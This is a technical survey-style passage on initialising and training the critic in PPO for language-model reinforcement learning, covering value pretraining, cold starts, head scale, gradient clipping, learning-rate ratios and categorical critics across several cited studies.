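A critic with its own trainable weights starts from a trained language model, because predicting the reward of an answer requires some understanding of the answer. The usual choices are the reward model, the supervised model and the current policy. The last two are the same at the start of an ordinary RLHF run, because the policy starts as the supervised model.

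The choice of starting weights also determines whether the critic needs a new value head. A reward model already ends in a layer that outputs one number, which the critic can reuse. A supervised model or a policy ends in a layer that predicts the next token, so the team replaces that layer with a new head. The team can then use the critic to train the policy from the first update (a cold start), or train the critic alone first, which is called value pretraining or critic warm-up.

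An inherited head outputs numbers on the scale of the reward model's scores, but this is of limited help because training often changes the scale. Zheng and colleagues normalise and clip the scores, and Huang and colleagues shift them. If the reward is verifiable, the old scale is irrelevant because the critic must predict values such as 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

A new head contains no information about reward. If it predicted zero everywhere, its explained variance (EV) would be 0 and, at $\lambda = 1$, every advantage would equal the return, so the critic would neither help nor hurt. In practice, new heads often start out worse than this because their random weights turn differences between hidden states into differences between predictions, which add noise to the advantages. The amount of noise depends partly on the scale of the initial weights. In the two cold starts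 described below, EV began between about −3 and −34.

### Why a reward model is a biased start

A reward model learns from finished answers, but a critic that starts from its weights must evaluate unfinished ones from the first update. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) blame this mismatch for a failure they saw when training a model to reason at length before answering. Soon after PPO began, the model's accuracy on validation problems fell and its answers became much shorter.

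The reward could not have directly caused the shortening, because it came from a program that checked only the final answer. Yuan and colleagues therefore examined the advantages and found that they tended to be higher for earlier tokens. They attribute this to the reward model, which gives low scores to incomplete text, so the critic's predictions rise as the answer becomes more complete. GAE treats each increase as an improvement made by the token at that point.

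High advantages at early positions are not enough to explain shorter answers, because a bonus shared by every possible next token cancels out on average. A formula from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, isolates the part that doesn't cancel. Let $e_j = V(s_j) - V^{\pi}(s_j)$ be the critic's error at token $j$. With $\gamma = 1$, the error in the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_t(V) - \hat{A}_t(V^{\pi}) = -e_t + (1-\lambda)\sum_{j>t} \lambda^{\,j-t-1}\, e_j .$$

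The term $-e_t$ is a shared bonus of this kind. The sum depends on what comes after the token, and is zero if the token ends the answer. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.95 and the critic underrates all unfinished text by 1. If the policy continues for another hundred tokens or more, the sum is about −20, and multiplying it by $1-\lambda$ gives an error close to −1. Continuing then appears almost 1 worse than stopping, on a scale where a wrong answer earns −1 and a correct one earns 1.

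This explains the collapse more precisely. A critic that undervalues unfinished text rewards the policy for finishing. At $\lambda = 1$ the second term disappears, so the same critic would not systematically favour short answers.

### Do the starting weights matter?

Zheng and colleagues had earlier found that the critic's starting weights matter little. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on helpful and harmless dialogue, with a learned reward model, and compared several critics, including one that started from the reward model and one that started from the supervised model with a randomly initialized head. These two runs converged to similar results and differed only in early numerical stability. In a further run, they trained the critic alone until its value loss approached zero before they began updating the policy, and training was more stable. They recommended pretraining the critic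 instead of using the usual learning-rate warm-up.

The comparison rests on training curves, which are a weak measure of quality in these experiments because, as the same researchers showed, reward can rise while human judges see no improvement. A reward model's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well PPO will perform. In a related test, their reward model predicted human choices about as well after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, yet PPO that started from the 200-step model performed badly. The reward model supplied both the rewards and the critic's initial weights, so the test does not show which of these caused the poor performance.

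Yuan and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a 32-billion-parameter model and a verifiable reward. Their method, VC-PPO, combines critic pretraining with separate values of $\lambda$ for the policy and the critic. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on one attempt, with a limit of 8,000 tokens. AIME is an American mathematics competition, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces is a collection of programming problems.

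| Method | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, critic from reward model | 5.6 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| VC-PPO without separate $\lambda$ values | 29.4 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
| Full VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.6 | 11.4 |

The rise in the AIME score from 5.6 to 29.4 may not be due to pretraining alone, because the middle row probably also used a different $\lambda$ from the first. Its AIME and GPQA scores are identical to those of a run that used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks, whereas plain PPO used 0.95. By the formula above, raising $\lambda$ to 1 removes the bias towards stopping even if the critic is no better, so this change could account for much of the gain. The table has no run that isolates the effect of pretraining by removing only that from VC-PPO.

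Two other results support pretraining more directly. After Yuan and colleagues pretrained the critic, answers no longer collapsed in length. They also varied the amount of pretraining. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy scored 20.6 on AIME with 50 steps of critic pretraining and 30.1 with 100.

Differences in answer length may explain part of the disagreement with Zheng and colleagues, because a long answer offers many more places to stop and stopping early does more harm. A chat reply that loses a paragraph may still be good, but a proof that loses its second half is not. The critic's errors also last longer in long answers. With $\lambda$ at 0.95 in the critic's training targets, the final reward has a weight of about 0.6% a hundred tokens before the end, so the critic's early predictions are trained mostly on its later ones. The bias itself hardly grows with length,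 because at $\lambda = 0.95$ the sum in the formula mostly covers the next few dozen tokens.

The type of reward may matter as much. When Zheng and colleagues trained with ordinary PPO, their learned reward model pushed the policy towards longer answers, which would counteract a push towards shorter ones. A program that checks the final answer does not reward length. When Zheng and colleagues compared critics, they also used a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point while the critic improves. Yuan and colleagues set this penalty to zero because their reward was harder to exploit.

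These explanations are plausible but untested. The two studies differ in answer length, reward, model size and KL penalty, and neither varies these factors one at a time. Yuan and colleagues did not compare a reward-model start with a supervised one, so their results do not show that switching to the supervised model would have prevented the collapse.

The papers disagree less in practice than their conclusions suggest. The final recipe of Zheng and colleagues starts the critic from the reward model and then pretrains it, as VC-PPO does. Long enough pretraining should also make the initial weights matter less, because it replaces the critic's earlier predictions.

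### How to pretrain a critic

Pretraining removes the moving target that makes a critic's task hard. While the policy stays fixed, so does its value function, and learning it is an ordinary regression problem. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the policy at the weights from which reinforcement learning will begin.
2. Sample answers from it and score them exactly as in the later run, including any shift, rescaling or clipping of the reward.
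3. Train the critic to predict, at each token, the return that the answer went on to earn. This corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, so the targets contain none of the critic's own predictions.
4. Measure the error on answers to prompts that the critic has not seen.
5. Save the critic when this error stops falling, then begin policy updates while the critic continues to learn from new answers.

Yuan and colleagues follow this outline except for the fourth step. They monitor the value loss and EV until the critic converges. A separate set of prompts is also useful because a large critic can memorise which answers succeeded. The critic sees far fewer independent outcomes than tokens. Without a KL penalty, every token in an answer has the same target, so a 10,000-token answer supplies one observed outcome.

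The held-out error should not fall to zero, because even a perfect critic cannot predict how each sampled answer will end. A training loss far below the held-out error is a sign of memorisation, so it is risky to copy the stopping rule that Zheng and colleagues describe, which is to train "until the loss approaches zero".

#### How long to continue

In Yuan and colleagues' runs, the value loss fell quickly at first and then much more slowly. They interpret the fast phase as the critic adjusting to the range of the rewards, and the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens make success more likely. A short warm-up may complete only the fast phase. The gain on AIME between 50 and 100 warm-up steps suggests the slow phase is worth the extra computation.

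Pretraining the critic for longer did not clearly help. After 150 steps, the AIME score was 25.1, five points lower than after 100 steps, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the critic had begun to overfit. Their other measurements give little support to this. GPQA stayed almost the same (48.5 and 48.4), while Codeforces and the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 32 attempts both rose slightly. A curve of the critic's error on held-out data would have been better evidence about overfitting than the final scores of three policies.

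*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a critic can learn in the slow phase. On a solution to a problem about a repeating sequence, the pretrained critic's prediction rose at the step that listed the possible values, and again at the step that showed the requested term was 4/5. A critic that only matched the average reward would not produce these rises, and a single baseline for the whole answer cannot provide this kind of information.

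### Which answers should the critic see?

Pretraining the critic on answers sampled from the initial policy teaches it the right value function for the first update, but those samples may leave out answers that become common later. Shen and colleagues measured how accuracy on long answers changed for a 35-billion-parameter model trained on problems with checkable answers. Among answers longer than 24,000 tokens, the initial policy got 5.0% right, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 gradient steps of reinforcement learning.

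Very few of the initial policy's long answers succeed. With rewards of 1 and −1, their average return is −0.90. A critic pretrained only on this policy's answers can therefore reach a low loss by predicting failure for every long answer, which leaves little training signal for distinguishing promising long answers from hopeless ones. The later policy's long answers have an average return of about 0.24, so a critic that had learned only the −0.90 average would underestimate their returns by more than 1 on average.

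Shen and colleagues pretrained one critic on 65,536 answers from the initial policy and another on 327,680 answers from policies of different strengths that they had saved from earlier experiments. The critic with broader data had higher explained variance (EV) and lower value loss early in reinforcement learning. The other critic gradually caught up as it learned from new answers. After 1,600 steps, the two policies averaged 80.78 and 79.86 on seven benchmarks.

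This difference of 0.92 points is hard to attribute to coverage, because the better critic also had nearly ten times as much text (7.08 billion tokens in the broader set and 0.74 billion in the narrower one). A fair test would give both critics the same number of answers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically measure variation between runs, and a gap of this size could be due to chance. The evidence for better predictions early in training is stronger than the evidence for a better final policy, although the amount of data confounds both.

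Mixing policies can also mislead the critic. If a strong policy wrote the answers, their returns overstate what a weaker policy would achieve from the same point. The critic with broader data therefore started with a partly wrong target for the initial policy. Its higher EV suggests that this error did less harm than the lack of successful long answers, at least with so much additional data.

Generating broad data also takes a lot of compute. Shen and colleagues pretrained the critic for a 397-billion-parameter model on 1.85 million answers containing 10 billion tokens. They could reuse answers from earlier training, but a team with a new model might have to complete one run before it could pretrain a critic for the next. A smaller and less varied set might be enough with a learned reward model, though none of these experiments tests that. Such a model gives nearly every answer a different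 score, so the reward varies even when successes are rare.

### Cold and warm starts in large runs

The clearest example of a cold start is one training campaign for *T1*, the 122-billion-parameter terminal agent, which used an untrained critic. The critic's EV began at −33.6 and was negative at 30 of the 58 logged steps. The variance of its errors was therefore initially 34.6 times that of the returns. Because the run used $\lambda = 1$, the advantages were equal to these errors, so subtracting the critic's predictions from the returns multiplied the variance by 34.6.

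In a later campaign, the critic first trained for one epoch on 14,601 terminal tasks. Unlike in the five warm-up steps above, the policy trained alongside it. The team then discarded that policy, kept the critic's weights, and used two more batches to recalibrate the critic before starting the main run. In this campaign, the critic's EV never went negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

The cold and warm runs differed in more than the warm-up. The cold run used one set of tasks and a reward of 1 for complete success and 0 otherwise. The warm run used another set and a reward equal to the number of passed checks divided by 20. The second reward is probably easier to predict, because half of the tasks had four checks or fewer and could earn at most 0.2, while a task with 20 checks could earn 1. A critic could therefore explain much of the variation by estimating the size of the task, without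 judging the agent's work. The gap between −33.6 and 0.71 to 0.86 shows how bad a cold critic can be, but it overstates the effect of warm-up alone.

During warm-up, the critic learned to predict complete success. The main run instead rewarded the agent for the number of checks passed, and the critic soon adapted. Apparently the useful part of its warm-up training was a representation of the agent's progress, which it could map onto a new scale with little additional data.

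A better critic did not always lead to a better policy. *T1* reports that in trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the critic's learning rate made EV first turn positive at step 30 instead of step 50, but the reward stayed flat. *T1* concludes that the critic can only learn to predict the reward it receives. If nearly every attempt at a hard task earns zero, predicting zero accurately does not help the policy improve.

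### Starting the policy before the critic is ready

Bai and colleagues studied a cold start under more controlled conditions, then proposed a way to avoid the separate pretraining stage. They began with SAO, a method that uses a critic and one answer per prompt. SAO relies on extensive value pretraining, and its pretrained critic is not public. They built LiSAO, a version of SAO without that stage, and compared it with GRPO, a widely used method that replaces the critic with a group baseline.

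Both methods trained 4-billion-parameter models for 500 steps on mathematics problems with checkable answers. In one setting the model wrote a solution directly, and in the other it could also run Python code. LiSAO's critic started from the policy's weights with a new head. It trained alone for ten steps of 128 answers each. That is 1,280 answers, compared with 65,536 in the smaller of the two *S3AC* data sets.

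Ten pretraining steps were not enough to bring EV up to zero before policy updates began. At that point, EV was about −3 on direct solutions and −5 on solutions with Python, and it reached zero near steps 30 and 36, respectively. At step 100, LiSAO trailed GRPO by 9.9 percentage points on direct solutions and by 6.0 with Python, averaged over three years of AIME problems.

The timing supports Bai and colleagues' explanation better with Python than on direct solutions. With Python, LiSAO fell behind at once, while the critic was at its worst, and recovered as EV rose. On direct solutions, it kept up with GRPO for about 50 steps and fell behind only after EV had become positive. Bai and colleagues suggest that a critic adds little on direct solutions because a single final reward gives the critic little basis for distinguishing between the tokens of one solution. Early noise may also have had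 a delayed effect, as Venkatraman and colleagues suspected in their Sudoku runs. EV alone is not enough to decide between these explanations.

LiSAO's cold critic slowed learning but did not cause the kind of collapse that Yuan and colleagues saw. The critic started from the policy's weights instead of the reward model's, and it used a $\lambda$ much closer to 1 for long answers. Either difference could have made the cold start less harmful.

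#### Group-based bootstrapping

The proposed remedy, Li2SAO, trains the policy with a group baseline until the critic is ready. The program samples eight answers to each prompt and computes the policy's advantages from their rewards alone:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The critic learns from the same answers, but its predictions do not yet affect the policy. Both networks can therefore begin training at the first step.

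During this phase the critic predicts the return minus the group's average reward. Bai and colleagues chose this target because a critic can lower its loss considerably just by recognising which prompts are easy, without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Subtracting the average removes that shortcut. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ and the group has $n$ answers, the average target after a partial answer $s$ is

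$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,\big(V^{\pi}(s) - p\big).$$

With eight answers and $p = 0.5$, a partial answer with an 80% chance of success has a target of about 0.26. The program leaves out groups in which all rewards are equal. This changes the target slightly, but better partial answers still have higher targets than worse ones.

Two additions help the critic distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The critic's loss excludes the opening tokens that a correct and an incorrect answer share, since those tokens don't indicate which answer will succeed. A ranking loss also penalises the critic unless its prediction at the end of a correct answer is at least 0.1 higher than at the end of an incorrect one.

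#### When to switch

The program switches to one answer per prompt, with advantages from the critic, once the moving averages of two measurements have stayed above their thresholds for ten consecutive steps. The EV of the critic's last-token predictions, measured against the centred rewards, must exceed 0.2. The critic must also rank the correct answer above the incorrect one in more than 65% of pairs. The switch cannot happen before step 60, and it happens at step 150 if these conditions have not been met by then. In the main runs, it happened at step 142 for direct solutions and step 137 with Python.

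The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved on one attempt, averaged over the three years.

| Method | Direct, step 100 | Direct, step 500 | Python, step 100 | Python, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| LiSAO | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| Li2SAO | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

Li2SAO's early lead over LiSAO is good evidence that a cold critic should not be used to train the policy. The critic cannot explain Li2SAO's lead over GRPO at step 100, because it was a separate network and the switch to using it was still about 40 steps away. That lead may come from the two methods' different rules for limiting policy updates, or it may be chance.

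An ablation also suggests that results vary substantially between runs. When Bai and colleagues trained the critic on ordinary returns instead of centred ones, the score on direct solutions to AIME 2025 at step 100 was 29.4% instead of 39.0%. The critic's target should not affect the policy before the switch, so the critic cannot explain this gap unless this variant switched unusually early. The differences of one to five points at step 500 therefore need repeated runs before anyone can rely on them.

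The switch criterion tests the critic only at the end of an answer, when the whole solution is visible, so a critic could pass without making useful predictions halfway through. The critic's target also changes abruptly at the switch, from centred returns to ordinary ones. For a prompt that the policy solves 80% of the time, the correct prediction before the first token jumps from 0 to 0.8. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test does not prove that the critic is calibrated for its new task. In their run on direct solutions, the change caused no visible damage, and accuracy on the training problems stayed level with GRPO's through step 200.

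The group phase did not make training slower overall. With eight processors split equally between writing answers and training, Li2SAO took 28.9 hours for the direct solutions, LiSAO 31.8 and GRPO 51.5. A group isn't complete until its slowest answer is finished, but Li2SAO uses groups only early in training, while answers are still short. GRPO's time fell to 36.4 hours when Bai and colleagues gave six of the eight processors to writing answers, so part of its disadvantage came from the equal split.

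## Controlling the critic's gradients

A critic with its own network cannot damage the policy's weights, but a new value head can still disrupt the critic. The backbone comes from a trained language model and needs only modest changes, while the head is randomly initialized. The same optimizer trains both, and in the first updates the head's weights account for nearly all of the gradient.

### Why a new head dominates

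As with a shared backbone, the gradient that a linear head passes down is $e_t\,w$, the prediction error times the head's weights. Here $e_t = V(s_t) - R$, and $R$ is the reward of the finished answer. The head's own gradient is the error times the hidden state:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\tfrac12 e_t^2 = e_t\,h_t.$$ Suppose the hidden state has 2,048 entries of size 1, which gives it a length of about 45. Head weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 form a vector of length 0.45, so the head's gradient is 100 times as large as the one entering the backbone. With a standard deviation of 1/2,049 it is about 2,000 times as large. These ratios are only a guide, because the gradient of the backbone's weights also depends on how strongly the hidden state responds to them.

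Shen and colleagues measured the imbalance in their 35-billion-parameter critic, which they trained on problems with checkable answers. During the first ten updates of value pretraining, the head's 2,048 weights accounted for more than 99% of the squared gradient norm, which is the sum of the squared gradients of all trainable weights.

### Gradient clipping and the scale of the head

Most training programs limit the gradient norm, a safeguard separate from PPO's clipped policy loss. If the norm $g$ exceeds a threshold $c$, the program multiplies every gradient by $c/g$. In one set of pretraining runs, the norm averaged about 14.4 over the first 20 updates. At that norm, a threshold of 1, which is common for policies, shrinks every gradient to about 7% of its original size, and a threshold of 10 shrinks it to about 69%.

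Clipping the total gradient norm shrinks the backbone's gradient by the same factor as the head's, although the backbone contributes almost nothing to that norm. If the total norm is about 14 and the head accounts for 99% of its square, the backbone's gradient has a norm of about 1.4. Clipping the total to 1 reduces the backbone's norm to about 0.1.

Shen and colleagues therefore raised the critic's threshold to 10. They also drew the head's initial weights with a standard deviation of $1/(H+1)$, where $H$ is the size of the hidden state, to keep the first predictions small. The table shows their results from testing both choices. "Early" and "final" are averages over the first and last 20 updates of pretraining.

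| Setting | Early loss | Final loss | Early gradient norm | Updates clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Head scale** (broad data, threshold 10) | | | | |
| $1/(H+1)$ | 0.45 | 0.21 | 4.3 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 5.8 | 2.0% |
| $0.1/(H+1)$ | 0.47 | 0.23 | 5.2 | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 17.5 | 26.3% |
| **Threshold** (initial policy's data, scale $1/(H+1)$) | | | | |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 14.5 | 12.5% |
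| 1 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 14.4 | 99.7% |
| None | 0.39 | 0.20 | 15.0 | n/a |

The head's initial scale made a clear difference early on. With rewards of 1 and −1, a critic that always predicts zero has a loss of exactly 0.5. The head that started at 0.01 did worse than this, although 0.01 is only about a third of the usual Xavier scale for a layer of this shape. The three smaller settings did slightly better than a constant zero, and they differed so little that the exact formula probably doesn't matter. By the end of pretraining, even the worst start was only 0.03 behind.

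The clipping threshold made no visible difference to the loss, which ended at the same value whether almost every update was clipped, one in eight, or none. This is probably because Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of recent gradient size, though these runs did not test that explanation. If clipping shrinks every gradient to 7% of its original size, the estimate shrinks by the same factor and the step stays the same.

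Clipping could still matter under Adam if the scaling factor varies widely between batches, because a noisy head would then make some batches count for much less than others. It could also matter if the gradients become so small that the constant Adam adds to the denominator, usually $10^{-8}$, is no longer negligible. But a backbone gradient of length 0.1, spread over 35 billion weights, averages about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per weight, still about fifty times that constant.

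The same reasoning limits how much a head with small weights protects the backbone. Adam scales tiny gradients up into steps of ordinary size, so a head with small random weights still moves the backbone in a random direction from the start. The backbone receives no gradient from the head only if the head's weights are exactly zero, and then only on the first update. Shen and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 3% of pretraining, which does keep the early steps small.

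A threshold of 10 is a sensible precaution because it leaves most gradients unchanged and still limits extreme ones, but there is little evidence for it. The comparison of thresholds covers only the pretraining loss, and no policy was trained with the resulting critics.

Starting the head at zero helps more when there is no pretraining. In the multi-turn tasks of *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a randomly initialised critic without warm-up made the policy collapse immediately. Zero weights and a bias of 0.1 prevented the collapse, and learning was faster because policy updates could begin at once. This head initially predicts 0.1 everywhere, so with $\gamma = 1$ and a single reward at the end, the advantage of token $t$ is $\lambda^{T-t}(R - 0.1)$. The answer's reward therefore determines whether its tokens become more or less likely, without interference from random differences between the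 critic's predictions.

### Freezing the attention layers

In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the problem instead to the critic's attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier ones. Their method, SAO, is the starting point for the LiSAO experiments. In their 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the critic's gradient norms were much larger than the policy's, and the excess came mainly from the attention layers. The expert layers, which consist of parallel blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them, were relatively stable.

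They froze the critic's attention layers and trained the experts. They hypothesize that the critic loses little because a pretrained model already knows which tokens to attend to. In the training curves, the partly frozen critic's gradient norm is much smaller and smoother than the full critic's. Part of the drop is automatic, because frozen weights don't count towards the norm.

The effect on the policy is better evidence, but it differs between benchmarks. On mathematics with Python, where a program checks the answers, the policy solved 97.3% of AIME 2025 problems with the critic's attention frozen and 90.6% with the critic fully trained. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, the figures were 74.8% and 74.5%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 6.7-point gap amounts to two problems. Averaging 16 evaluations reduces the noise from sampling answers, but it doesn't show how much results would vary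 between training runs.

The two diagnoses are compatible. Shen and colleagues froze the attention layers, following SAO, before they measured the head, so their 99% is a share of the remaining gradient. They also measured the first ten updates of pretraining, whereas Hou and colleagues compared the critic with a policy during reinforcement learning, after value pretraining.

The equations also predict a shift during training from large gradients in the head to large gradients in the backbone. The head's gradient is larger than the one entering the backbone by a factor equal to the hidden state's norm divided by the norm of the head's weights. As those weights grow from near zero, this factor falls and more of the gradient reaches the backbone, where the attention layers could then dominate. Testing this would require recording the gradient norms of the head, attention and expert layers throughout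 a single run with nothing frozen.

An MoE critic loses little trainable capacity when its attention is frozen. In the 122-billion-parameter model of *T1*, the experts hold 116.0 billion of the 121.4 billion weights counted. Dense models, which are common in RLHF, have a larger share of their weights in attention, so the SAO result may not apply to them.

### Learning rates

Because Adam largely removes the scale of the gradient, the learning rate controls the critic's speed much more directly than clipping does. Under Adam, each weight moves by about the learning rate per update. With 2,048 head weights and hidden entries of size 1, the head can change a prediction by at most about 0.002 per update at a rate of $10^{-6}$, and by 0.02 at $10^{-5}$. The head alone would need at least about 500 updates at the lower rate, or 50 at the higher one, to move a prediction from 0 to 1. The backbone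 also learns, which shortens the time, but a new head still learns slowly at the policy's usual rate.

Most teams therefore give the critic a higher learning rate than the policy. *Start Classifying* (2026), which compares loss functions for critics, uses $10^{-6}$ for the policy and twice that for the critic. Shen and colleagues and Hou and colleagues use the same policy rate, but set the critic's five times as high. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) reports that verl, a widely used training library, has a default ratio of 10. The detailed settings in *T1* give a ratio of 15 for its main run, although its introduction gives 30.

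The most direct test of the ratio comes from the 27-billion-parameter trial runs of *T1*, where the reward came from executed tests. Raising the ratio from 10 to 20 lifted EV from −39 to 0.11, and a ratio of 30 shortened the warm-up further. However, −39 is similar to the EV of the larger model's cold critic at its first step, so −39 and 0.11 may come from different points in training. EV also became positive sooner with a higher ratio, which is a safer measure of the gain, though it brought no higher reward.

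Shen and colleagues justify the higher rate with two-timescale theory, in which the critic learns faster than the policy so that its predictions can keep up with the policy's changes. But in practice each answer supplies only one noisy return, and a very fast critic will fit that noise. The trials used ratios no higher than 30 and did not identify the point at which this becomes harmful. Extra passes over each batch also speed up the critic, so a ratio that suits one recipe may be too low or too high in another.

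### Clipping the value loss

The clipped value loss, which limits how far a prediction moves within one batch, is optional. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it a stabilising detail that many implementations omit. For example, the sample RLHF code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a plain squared error.

The use of value clipping in successful runs is weak evidence that it helps. *T1* clips at 0.2 and Shen and colleagues also use a clipped loss, but neither compares it with an unclipped one. In the clearest test, which used simulated robots, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that value clipping hurt performance whatever the threshold. Those critics were small and started from random weights, so the result may not hold for a pretrained language model.

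Value clipping calls for caution in RLHF because it can slow a new critic's learning. If the reward model's scores average 5 and a new head predicts 0, a threshold of 0.2 removes a token's gradient once its prediction has risen by 0.2 within a batch. The critic then needs about 25 batches to reach the average, and nearly every advantage is too high until it does. With rewards between 0 and 1, the same threshold rarely matters because the head's predictions change slowly anyway. Value clipping is more useful when the critic makes many passes over a batch, or when it shares a backbone with the policy and a large value gradient would disturb both.

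### Bounding the prediction

A linear head can predict any number, including rewards that no answer could earn. Qi and colleagues confine the prediction to the range of the reward. If $z$ is the output of the linear head, the value becomes

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arctan z\right).$$

They tested this on 1,460 mathematics problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a sound method should reach almost full reward. PPO's policy loss caused a separate collapse, so they first replaced it with one that limits the absolute change in a token's probability. As a stress test, they then set $\lambda$ to 0.99 for both the advantages and the critic's targets. The linear head predicted values outside the range from 0 to 1 and training was unstable, but with the bound, the reward approached 1.

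The stress test especially favors the bound because, at $\lambda$ below 1, the critic's targets contain its own predictions, so an impossible value at one token can spread to others. With $\lambda$ at 1, the new policy loss had been stable even with a linear head. The bound still helped in a less extreme setting, with 40,300 problems and observed rewards as the critic's targets. Removing it there slowed the rise in reward and lowered the score on AIME 2025.

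One experiment is closer to RLHF because a language model graded open-ended answers against written criteria. The complete recipe learned faster than a critic baseline and ended with a slightly higher reward. The recipe also removed per-batch advantage normalisation, so the bound may explain only part of the improvement.

A team with a learned reward model has to bound the model's scores, for example by clipping them, before it can use this method. The range may also need room for KL penalties, which add to the return. A tight bound shrinks the critic's gradients, because the slope of $V$ with respect to $z$ is $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})/\big(\pi(1+z^2)\big)$. For rewards from 0 to 1, the slope is 0.32 when the critic predicts 0.5 but only 0.03 when it predicts 0.9. Under squared error, the critic is therefore slow to correct a wrong prediction near either bound.

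### Classification in place of regression

A categorical critic avoids the weak slope and also bounds the error signal. It divides the range of values into $m$ bins, predicts a probability $p_i$ for each, and uses the average $\sum_i p_i z_i$ as its value, where $z_i$ is the centre of bin $i$. The training program turns each return into target probabilities $q_i$ and minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$. If $W$ is the head's weight matrix, the gradient entering the backbone is

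$$W^{\top}(p - q).$$

When a critic predicts probabilities over value bins and is trained with cross-entropy, the gradient at its logits is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities. The absolute values of these differences never add up to more than 2, however large the reward. Multiplying the rewards and bins by ten leaves this gradient unchanged, whereas under squared error the gradient entering the backbone eventually grows about a hundredfold. The rest of PPO stays the same because the policy update uses only the average of the predicted distribution.

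*Start Classifying* tested several ways to build the target on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 or 0. One-hot targets put all the probability in one bin, two-hot targets divide it between the two nearest bins so that the average is exact, and HL-Gauss spreads it over neighbouring bins in a bell curve. The Bernoulli critic has only two outcomes, success and failure. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over five competitions.

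| Critic | Accuracy on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.88% | 38.48% |
| Bernoulli | 15.50% | 45.67% |
| One-hot | 14.86% | 43.55% |
| Two-hot | 17.55% | 45.00% |
| HL-Gauss | 18.74% | 48.06% |

Classification by itself did not raise single-attempt accuracy. The one-hot critic has as many outputs as the HL-Gauss critic but did worse than squared error, so a larger head doesn't explain the HL-Gauss result either. The construction of the target seems to matter. The best HL-Gauss run used a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.75 bins, and widening it to one bin lowered accuracy to 17.00%, below that of the two-hot critic.

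HL-Gauss also predicted outcomes more accurately, with a mean squared error 19.4% lower than the regression critic's on partial answers to AIME 2024 problems. The gap was widest where the policy would probably fail, because the regression critic was too optimistic there. *Start Classifying* also treats balance between positive and negative advantages as a sign of quality, and HL-Gauss made them almost equal in size. This balance is a less reliable sign than prediction error, because it depends on how often the policy succeeds. If a fraction $p$ of the tokens belong to successful answers, the average advantage under an unbiased critic is $p/(1-p)$ times as large in size for failures as for successes, and this ratio equals 1 only when $p$ is one half.

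The comparison may also understate how well squared error can perform. All the critics learned at only twice the policy's rate, while other recipes use ratios of 5 to 15, and regression critics may need the higher rate more than the others do. Still, the same change of loss brought gains of about two points with a 4-billion-parameter model, with Python tools and with web search, so the advantage is at least consistent under these settings.

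Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, found that a two-outcome cross-entropy loss improved the policy more than squared error did, which conflicts with the Bernoulli result. With the policy held fixed, they also compared changes in the critic's predicted value between points in an answer with estimates from many sampled continuations at each point. The squared-error critic got the direction of change right 50.5% of the time and the cross-entropy critic 50.7%, both close to chance. A better loss can thus help the policy without teaching the critic which steps in an answer matter.

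Their own critic produces an increment $f(s_i)$ at each token and adds the increments up:

$$V(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \le t} f(s_i)\Big).$$

By Bayes' rule, when the reward is 1 or 0, each new token changes the log-odds of success by an amount that depends on how much likelier the token is in successful answers than in failed ones. The critic predicts the log-odds as a sum of these increments. With cross-entropy averaged over $T$ tokens, the gradient at increment $i$ is $\frac1T \sum_{t \ge i} (V(s_t) - R)$, so each increment is trained on the errors at its own position and every later one. The critic got the direction right 52.7% of the time, which is still modest, but with an 8-billion-parameter model the policy's average accuracy on mathematics was 8.4 points higher than with ordinary PPO.

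The cumulative critic is sensitive to the choice of loss. When Wang and colleagues trained it with squared error, the policy soon deteriorated. A plausible explanation is that squared error multiplies each term of the gradient by $V(1-V)$, which is close to zero whenever $V$ is near 0 or 1. Because the critic sums thousands of increments, $V$ can easily end up near the wrong extreme, where the critic receives almost no correction.

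None of these classification results was obtained with a learned reward model. HL-Gauss and two-hot targets can represent any bounded score, so they would need little change for RLHF once a team has chosen the range. The two-outcome loss and the cumulative critic assume that every answer either succeeds or fails.

### Settings to try, in order

This order puts cheap changes first and leaves those that alter the critic's design until later.

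1. **Head initialisation.** Set the weights to zero or to a standard deviation of $1/(H+1)$, and keep the head in 32-bit precision. Set the bias to the average return of a sample of answers, which removes the shared error that an arbitrary reward offset would cause.
2. **Critic learning rate.** Start at five times the policy's rate. Try 10 and then 20 if EV stays below zero, and stop raising it once EV no longer improves.
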